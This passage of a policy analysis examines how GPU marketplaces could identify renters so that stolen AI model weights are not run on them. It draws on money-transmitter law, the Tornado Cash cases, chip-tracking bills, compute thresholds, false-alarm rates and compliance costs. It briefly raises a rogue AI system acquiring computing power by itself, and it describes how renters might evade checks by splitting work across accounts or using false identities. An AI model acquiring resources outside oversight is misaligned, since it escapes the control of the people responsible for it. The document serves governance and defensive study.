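| Host | Can shut down the machine | Can close the lease and shut down the machine |
| Data center | Can disconnect the host's server | Same, if the server is in a data center |
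| Card or crypto payment firm | Can refuse the next payment | Can refuse new purchases of credit |
| Stablecoin issuer | Can freeze coins the renter has not spent | Same, until the renter exchanges them for the network's tokens |
| Chip maker | No direct way to stop it | Same |

The duty to identify renters and the duty to stop a rental could fall on different parties. A platform company can collect identity information once for thousands of hosts, and each host can respond to an order about its own machine. Where a network has no company that deals with the renter, the law could forbid hosts to accept renters who lack a credential. Such a law would reach only hosts in countries that adopted it, but every machine, unlike software on a blockchain, is located in some country.

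### Who counts as a money transmitter?

Financial regulators have faced a similar problem with cryptocurrency, where software can do work that banks used to do. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) applies anti-money-laundering rules to money transmitters, businesses that accept money or a substitute for it from one person and pass it to another person or place. They have to register, keep records, run an anti-money-laundering program and report suspicious activity.

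Renting out a computer doesn't make someone a money transmitter. FinCEN's *Application of Money Services Business regulations to the rental of computer systems* (2014) responded to a company that rented out machines for mining cryptocurrency, for 24 hours to 30 days at a time. The company had no access to customers' wallets and didn't handle cryptocurrency for them. FinCEN concluded that its rules didn't cover the rental, even if a customer used the coins to fund a currency exchange. The ruling depended on the facts the company described, but a GPU host that only supplies a machine is in a similar position.

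FinCEN issued broader guidance on cryptocurrency businesses in May 2019. Under this guidance, whether a wallet provider is a money transmitter depends on who owns the money, where it is stored, whether the owner deals directly with the payment system, and whether the provider has total independent control over the money. A company that holds customers' coins and sends them on request is a money transmitter, but one that only supplies software for people to manage their own coins is not.

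The guidance applies the same idea to decentralized applications, which are programs that run on a blockchain. If such a program accepts and transmits value, the definition of a money transmitter can apply to the program, its owners or operators, or both. Writing the program does not by itself make a developer a money transmitter, but anyone who uses it to run a transmission business for others is one. The guidance also excludes websites that only let buyers and sellers find each other and agree on a price, if the two parties settle the payment themselves elsewhere.

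Vast.ai takes payments from renters and pays hosts, so it does more than run a website that matches them. But US rules exempt some payments connected to the sale of goods or services, and these exemptions probably cover most ordinary GPU marketplaces. Akash's blockchain holds the renter's deposit and pays the host without an employee's approval. FinCEN's rules would be more likely to apply to Overclock Labs, which created Akash, if it controlled customers' wallets.

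Even a platform that qualified as a money transmitter would have to look for suspicious payments, not suspicious uses of GPUs. A $23,400 payment for a month on an eight-H200 server might be normal for an AI company. The useful lesson for compute is to assign the duty according to control, so a compute law could cover anyone who can grant or end a renter's access to a machine, whatever that party calls itself.

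### The Tornado Cash cases

Tornado Cash was a test case for government regulation of software that nobody controls. Users deposited cryptocurrency into a shared pool and later withdrew the same amount to another wallet, which hid the link between the two wallets. The pools were smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out transactions automatically. Some people used them for ordinary privacy, but North Korean hackers also used them to launder stolen coins.

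On August 8, 2022, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which barred Americans from dealing with its website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, froze coins at the listed addresses, and GitHub removed the project's pages, but the smart contracts kept running.

Six Tornado Cash users brought *Van Loon v. TREA*. Judge Willett (2024), writing for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, distinguished mutable contracts, which some person or group can still change, from immutable ones, which nobody can change or remove. Tornado Cash's developers originally controlled the pools. In 2020, they gave up that control in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, which made at least 20 contracts immutable.

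The court ruled on November 26, 2024, that the immutable contracts were not the "property" of a foreign person or organization, so the Treasury could not block them under the sanctions law. As Levin, McDonald and colleagues explain in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*, the court reasoned that nobody can own the contracts or keep others from using them, and that they continued to work despite the sanctions. Judge Willett suggested that Congress could update the law, which dates from the 1970s.

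The ruling was narrow. Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024) notes that the users challenged only the sanctions on the immutable contracts, although the designation also covered wallet addresses and the website. Money Laundering News' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Designation of Tornado Cash Immutable Smart Contracts* (2024) adds that authorities can still pursue individuals because "invariably, people are involved in a technology." The Treasury nevertheless removed Tornado Cash entirely from its sanctions list in March 2025.

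Prosecutors had meanwhile charged Roman Storm, one of the developers, with conspiring to launder money, run an unlicensed money transmitting business and violate sanctions. In August 2025, a Manhattan jury convicted him on the unlicensed business charge but could not agree on the other two. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* reports that prosecutors asked for an October 2026 retrial on those two charges. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction for lack of evidence, and as of spring 2026 she had not ruled.

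Prosecutors allege that Roman Storm, a developer of Tornado Cash, knowingly helped criminals hide more than $1 billion. Storm argues that he wrote open-source code for a protocol he didn't control. According to CryptoPotato's *DOJ Pushes for Retrial of Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm*, he also complains that the prosecution conflicts with the government's own policy, including its decision to lift sanctions on Tornado Cash. A Justice Department memo had said that the department would not target such services for what their users do. Storm's conviction shows that a developer can be at serious legal risk even when a program runs by itself, but the unresolved charges make it hard to say how much continuing control or knowledge the law requires.

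A case against an ordinary operator was simpler. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran a similar service called Bitcoin Fog. On appeal, the parties disputed, among other things, whether prosecutors had reliable evidence linking him to the service and whether they had charged him in the right place. Those issues are common in criminal cases and don't depend on whether anyone can own a piece of code.

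### What carries over to compute

The Fifth Circuit's reasoning would not protect a GPU host. The software that matches the host with a renter might be beyond anyone's control, but the model still has to run on a server, and a server has an owner who can keep others from using it and can switch it off. If a government sanctioned a foreign host, it could clearly treat the server as the host's property.

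Akash's token holders can change its software, and they have already approved a move to another blockchain. Tornado Cash's token holders could not alter its pools, which were immutable contracts. A network that can rebuild its payment system could presumably add an identity requirement, so Akash's developers and voters would struggle to claim that compliance was technically impossible. It would be harder to decide which of them should be held responsible if they refused to comply.

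Some of the financial precedent does not apply to compute hosts. Storm's conviction rests on a law against transmitting money without a license, and US law has no comparable license for renting out computers. Prosecutors could use theft or computer crime laws to charge a host who knowingly ran stolen weights, but a host who only failed to ask for a customer's name would usually not have broken those laws. Lawmakers would have to create a screening duty before anyone could enforce it.

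Stolen models are also harder to recognize than stolen coins. Investigators can follow coins from a hacked wallet on a public ledger, and the issuer can freeze them if they are stablecoins. An Akash lease records the hardware and the price, but nothing that distinguishes a stolen model from an open-weight one. Stopping a rental doesn't recover the weights either, because the thief can keep another copy. Identifying renters in advance therefore matters more for computing, because authorities can't trace and freeze a stolen model later.

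### Rules that already identify sellers

Platforms in many industries have to identify their sellers. Article 30 of the EU's Digital Services Act might require a GPU marketplace to identify its professional hosts. The platform must make its best efforts to check each seller's information, for example by using free official databases or asking for documents, and must suspend any seller that doesn't correct false information. Sellers must also promise to offer only products or services that comply with EU law.

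The article also requires the platform to show customers the seller's name and contact details. Consumers on a GPU marketplace would learn more about a host than the ID number and country that Vast.ai displays, but hosts would still learn nothing about the renters. A marketplace that served only businesses could fall outside the rule, and many customers who need an eight-GPU server are businesses.

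The US INFORM Consumers Act requires online marketplaces to verify sellers who make at least 200 sales worth a total of $5,000 or more in a year. It covers new physical products sold to consumers, so it would not apply to GPU rentals. Rules written for online shops and apartment rentals often have this problem.

Tax rules have similar gaps. The EU directive DAC7 requires platforms to report sellers' names, addresses, tax numbers and earnings, but only for selling goods, renting out property or vehicles, and personal services. Renting out a computer doesn't clearly fit any of these. US tax forms cover more kinds of income, and American GPU platforms already use them for some hosts. These forms record what a host earned, but not which customer paid for which hours.

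These rules could still help an investigation, because a verified host is easier to contact and its logs may show when a renter connected. The rules also show that platforms can check thousands of people when the law requires it. But sellers have a strong reason to cooperate because they want to be paid, while a renter with a valid card may choose a platform that asks for less information. A rule for renters would therefore need to cover most of the platforms with suitable servers.

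### Tracking chips under the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is a US bill meant to keep exported AI chips from reaching China and other restricted countries. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to locate those chips. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), the methods allowed would be inspections, sworn statements from companies, and signals from the chips themselves.

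Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains one way of using signals. A trusted server at a known location sends a message to the chip. The chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the reply took. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, which gives an upper limit on the chip's distance:

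maximum distance = round-trip time in milliseconds × 200 km ÷ 2

If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending it a request, the chip is at most 400 km away. It could be in Malaysia, Singapore or part of Indonesia, but it can't be in China. Readings from several servers can narrow the area. Slow connections make the chip seem farther away than it is, so a long delay is less informative than a short one.

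Whether this would work for large numbers of chips has been disputed. In March 2026, the US semiconductor industry's trade association, which includes NVIDIA, called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, later said that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Infobae reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not confirm his account.

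NVIDIA's later decisions make Foster's account more believable. In late November 2026, it announced that it would require some AI cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking which chips a provider has and where they are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs and that NVIDIA will also inspect customers' sites after delivery. A chip maker can therefore set conditions for cloud companies without waiting for a law, and could in principle also require them to identify their customers.

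The bill was close to passing by early December 2026. A House committee approved it in March (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). The Senate later included it in its version of the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill amid*, 2026). House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the final version (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

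Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported that he agreed on December 3 and that people familiar with the talks expected the final text within days. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed a defense bill every year for decades. The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, with provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centers. Those provisions target Chinese companies as customers, not renters in general.

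A chip's location doesn't show who is renting it. If a server in Japan runs a university's model on Monday and a stolen model on Tuesday, the chips' identity and location stay the same, and only the platform's or host's rental records show that the customer changed. A tracking system would detect no smuggling, because neither customer moved the hardware. The bill would also require chip makers to report credible signs that chips had gone to unauthorized users or places, but a chip maker would seldom learn that an ordinary server had a new renter.

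Location data could still help investigators find a host, especially if someone kept a reliable register of which chips each company owned. The investigators would then need the host or platform to identify the renter.

Tracking can't switch off a chip either. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require operators to have licenses for advanced chips and each chip to verify its license before connecting. A licensed operator could still rent the server to a thief. Hardware that ran only licensed weights would address model theft more directly, but it is still a proposal.

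## How small a rental would a screening rule have to cover, and what would that cost?

A screening rule would have to cover rentals as small as one eight-GPU server, possibly for only a day. The best-known proposals would apply only at the scale of frontier training, which takes roughly 5,000 times more computing than that server could do in a month. Staff, secure record-keeping, false alarms and lost customers would cost more than the identity checks themselves, which are cheap.

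### Thresholds built for training

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require cloud companies to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a frontier model. The customer would have to provide proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and ultimate owners, and a general description of its work. The cloud company would verify the details, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government.

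They measured usage in operations, single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. They suggested starting at the number used to train models like GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. At that level, only a handful of projects would have qualified in 2023. They argued that a much lower threshold would collect too much information to be useful and burden companies less able to afford it. Orders for thousands of GPUs also usually go through a sales team, so the provider already knows something about the buyer.

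Egan and Heim expected nearly all customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it. Providers would count the hours each customer used each chip, as they already do for billing, with warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. Egan and Heim explicitly left inference out of their scope, so they omitted small renters deliberately.

Later that year, Heim and Egan submitted a comment to the Commerce Department, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023), supporting a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the figure in President Biden's order on AI. They also wanted the government to collect regional totals of smaller-scale use every six months. These totals might reveal a surge in demand from China, but one rented server would not be noticeable. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also proposed identity checks only for customers above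 set computing thresholds.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for auditing how much computing a customer has used:

operations = peak operations per second × utilization × seconds in use × number of chips

Eight H100s running at full speed, 989 trillion operations per second each, would perform about 2 × 10²² operations in 30 days. At that rate, they would take about 400 years to reach the 10²⁶ threshold. If all 25 free nodes in the middle estimate had eight H200s each, which calculate at the same speed, together they would perform about 5 × 10²³ operations in a month, or about 1/200 of the threshold.

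Actual inference uses even fewer operations, because the GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. A model needs roughly two operations per active parameter to produce a token, so Mistral Large 4 would use about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations in a month at 5,000 tokens a second.

Lowering the threshold to 2 × 10²² operations would not solve the problem, because an eight-H200 server running at full speed would take a month to reach it and could generate about 13 billion tokens in that time. A rule meant to identify renters before the rental starts has to be based on the hardware they request.

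### Limits by number of chips

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, sets a limit much closer to the right size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would let a group of chips stay outside monitored facilities only if it had no more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing speed and 1,280 GB of memory. The limit applies to chips in one place and to chips networked to work together.

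Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 partly because 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the level above which the treaty would ban training. Few individuals own that many chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They also expected groups of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find, so a lower limit would be harder to enforce. But they acknowledged the limit might have to fall to eight.

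The table applies both limits to hardware discussed earlier, assuming that the lower one would also halve the memory limit to 640 GB.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | GPU memory | Above the draft limit? | Above half the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s | 8 | 640 GB | No | No, exactly at it |
| Eight H200s | 8 | 1,128 GB | No | Yes, because of memory |
| Four B200s | 9.1 | About 715 GB | No | Yes |
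| Two linked servers with eight H100s each | 16 | 1,280 GB | No, exactly at it | Yes |
| Eight B200s | 18.2 | 1,430 GB | Yes | Yes |

The lower limit would cover every setup in the table that can comfortably run a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits. But the treaty limits where people can keep chips without limiting who can rent them. Its inspectors would mainly look for prohibited training, and monitored data centers could keep running existing models. Running a stolen copy could look like permitted use, so the treaty would need a separate requirement to identify renters.

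### What billing and usage records can show

Providers already have most of the information they need to apply a limit based on hardware. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which drew on interviews with large and small providers, found that they record each customer's hardware and hours for billing. Customers can fake much of their personal information but can't easily change those records, so a platform can be fairly sure that an account rented eight H200s for 200 hours, even if it doesn't know who owns the account.

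Many providers also collect data on power use, network traffic and how busy the chips are. *Governing Through the Cloud* concludes that this is probably enough to distinguish large-scale training from large-scale inference. Training tends to keep thousands of chips steadily busy with little internet traffic, while a model serving users sends and receives data all day.

Providers can learn much less about theft from these signals. In one test, software identified with 95% accuracy which of ten types of AI model was running, but the researchers had run most of the workloads themselves under fairly uniform conditions. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that even a 5% error rate may be too high if providers report customers to a regulator. Identifying a particular model generally requires access to the customer's code or data, which providers don't normally inspect. *Comprehensive AI governance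 requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) doubts that misuse would require an unusual enough amount of inference for a provider to notice.

*Beyond Training* also points out that inference services receive huge numbers of small, automated requests, which makes screening harder for a company that sells answers from a model. But a marketplace that rents out a whole server has one customer for hours or weeks and can check that customer once, before the rental starts.

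### Three possible rules

Lawmakers could require an identity check for every GPU account, as MicroDC's terms already do. Everyone would have to show a government ID, even to rent one gaming card for an evening. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* calls checks on every data center customer "massively burdensome".

A size-based rule would require a check only for larger rentals. For example, it could apply to anyone who rents at least 600 GB of GPU memory, in one machine or several linked ones, for more than 24 hours in a month. This would cover servers with eight 80 GB GPUs, which can run a somewhat smaller frontier model. The 24-hour allowance would leave room for short experiments, but an eight-H200 server could generate about 430 million tokens in that time for $768. If lawmakers are worried about harms that require only a few good answers from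 a model, they should drop the allowance.

Risk-based checks would instead depend on warning signs, such as a suspicious payment or a sudden change in account behavior. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* recommends managing risk throughout an account's life and having providers share data through a consortium. This would help with hijacked accounts, which can pass a check at sign-up because the original owner was honest. *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services*, from the same institute, describes a criminal market in stolen cloud credentials, many of them for dormant accounts. A platform has good reason to question a dormant account that suddenly rents eight H200s.

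| Rule | One copy of the model | Copies spread over several accounts | Renter with a false identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every GPU account | Records a name but doesn't detect the model | Checks every account; can link those that use the same ID | Stops simple inventions; can miss stolen or borrowed identities |
| Check by memory and hours | Same, once the rental passes the limit | Checks each account whose server passes the limit | Same |
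| Check by risk | Works only if something looks unusual | Can link accounts with shared payment or login details | May notice a hijacked account; can miss a well-prepared renter |

Hyperdimensional argues that people who know a training threshold can avoid being checked by dividing the work into pieces below it. Dividing a training run is technically hard, but ten copies of a finished model can run under ten accounts without communicating, so a threshold on each customer's total use could miss them. A memory limit would be harder to avoid, because each copy still needs a whole server. Splitting one copy across smaller machines would slow it down, and the rule could count the combined memory of linked machines.

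Platforms would still have to share information to discover that one person was behind several accounts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a provider's records don't show what a customer does elsewhere. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, which lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists. It works poorly if a customer uses a different name at each company. US competition law may also restrict such sharing, although federal agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns.

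None of these rules reliably stops a renter with a convincing false identity. Banks sometimes investigate their riskiest customers in depth, even commissioning intelligence reports on a company's owners. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes such checks as realistic for frontier developers because there are few of them. The same checks would be hard to justify for everyone who rents a server at $32 an hour.

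An AI agent acting alone might have more trouble getting past screening than a human criminal would. Egan and Heim suggest verifying that customers are legitimate legal entities so that a rogue AI system can't acquire computing power by itself. A liveness check might serve the same purpose.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a platform has 10,000 renters, of whom 10 are running stolen models. These are invented numbers, as are the error rates that follow. A risk-based check flags 90% of the illicit renters and 2% of the others:

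illicit renters flagged = 10 × 90% = 9

honest renters flagged = 9,990 × 2% ≈ 200

Only 9 of the 209 flagged renters are illicit, or about one in 23. If only one of the 10,000 renters were illicit, the check would have a 90% chance of catching that renter and would produce about 200 false alarms. There is no publicly reported case of a stolen frontier model on a marketplace, so the real proportion could easily be lower still.

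How the platform responds to a flag matters as much as the error rate. Showing an ID would take each of the 200 honest people a few minutes, while blocking them could interrupt their work and drive them to a competitor. If the platform reported all 209 to the police, investigators would spend most of their time on innocent people.

The platform could greatly reduce false alarms by applying the size limit first. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 renters use servers above the limit, including all 10 illicit renters. The same check would still flag nine illicit renters but only about 10 honest ones, so nearly half of the alarms would be correct. This is a strong reason to combine the two rules, but the estimate assumes that the check works equally well on people who rent large servers. Honest customers in that group may look more like model thieves than people renting gaming cards do.

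### What the checks would cost

There seems to be no official cost estimate for a rule limited to large GPU servers. The closest estimate is for the US proposal of January 2024, which would have covered foreign customers of every kind of IaaS. That proposal could have cost providers up to $170 million a year, according to Cyware's *US IaaS Providers Face 'Know Your Customer' Regulation* (2024). CyberMaterial's *US IaaS Faces Customer Verification* (2024) puts the number of affected providers and resellers at 1,837. Together, these figures give an average of up to about $92,500 each a year, though large providers would presumably pay much more than small ones.

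Checking one person costs little by comparison. The next table assumes $2 for an automated check of an ID and a selfie, and $100 of staff time to review a flagged account. Neither price is a supplier quote. The numbers of renters come from the example above.

| Rule | ID checks | Staff reviews | Direct cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every GPU account | 10,000 | 0 | $20,000 |
| Check everyone above the size limit | 500 | 0 | $1,000 |
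| Review accounts flagged for risk | 0 | 209 | $20,900 |
| Check everyone above the size limit and review those flagged | 500 | 19 | $2,900 |

These costs exclude software, legal advice, secure storage, the staff to run the program, and lost business. If a customer who would have rented an eight-H200 server for a month leaves instead of uploading a passport, the host loses $23,400 in rent, which is more than the direct cost of any rule in the table.

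The average of $92,500 would be about 0.3% of annual revenue for an independent provider the size of QumulusAI. For a host with one eight-H200 server, it would be about a third of the most that server could earn in a year. Small hosts would therefore need a platform or specialist firm to do the checks for them.

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. That covers a broader system, including continuous monitoring of payments, so it is a poor guide to the cost of checking a few thousand server renters. A government would also have to pay people to inspect GPU platforms and penalize those that ignored the rule. US banks, for example, largely ignored their reporting duties for more than a decade, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports.

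### Objections and replies

Some critics doubt that identity checks would reduce abuse. NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure* (2023) explains that in December 2022 the White House asked the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a group of industry experts, how to keep foreign hackers from abusing American internet services. The CyberWire's *NSTAC report offers guidance on combating abuse of domestic infrastructure* reports that the committee thought checks at sign-up were unlikely to reduce the abuse and would probably do more harm than good. An Amazon executive helped write NSTAC's report, according to The Record, and Amazon would have had to carry out the checks.

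NSTAC's conclusion deserves some weight despite that interest, because false identities and stolen accounts are real problems. But the committee was considering ordinary cloud services, which have many more sellers than eight-H200 servers do.

Privacy is a more serious objection to checking every account. A marketplace with many thousands of customers would have to hold their documents or trust a contractor to do so, and a single breach could expose them all. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* cites criticism that customer checks conflict with privacy rules, and IBM raised concerns about international clients' data in response to the 2024 proposal. A size-based rule would exempt most renters. Platforms could also delete the documents after verification and keep only a record of the result, though investigators would then have less information.

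Small firms and researchers would still bear some of the burden. *Governing Through the Cloud* avoids this by limiting its proposal to the few companies that work at the frontier, but a rule for single servers couldn't do the same, because a university group studying a trillion-parameter open-weight model would need the same hardware as a thief. Letting renters reuse one verification on several platforms would reduce the work, and institutions could vouch for their members. People without an accepted ID, or with good reason to hide their research from their own government, would remain at a disadvantage.

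If only one country adopted the rule, some customers and providers would move elsewhere, and those with something to hide would have the most reason to do so. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests an international body to align national rules, like the one that sets standards against money laundering. Countries that make advanced chips could also sell them only to places that adopt the standards. This could work while those countries control the supply of the best chips, but some governments might still use lax rules to attract business.

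Constitutional limits would matter most if the US government required providers to look inside customers' machines. Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* that the government can probably require reports of objective facts, such as how much computing power a customer used and for how long. Forcing a provider to give the government access to encrypted customer data might be an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. Ordering it to write software that decrypts the data might violate the First Amendment, since courts can treat code as speech. A size-based rule would be less open to constitutional challenge because it needs only the customer's identity and billing records, though those records would not show which model the customer was running.
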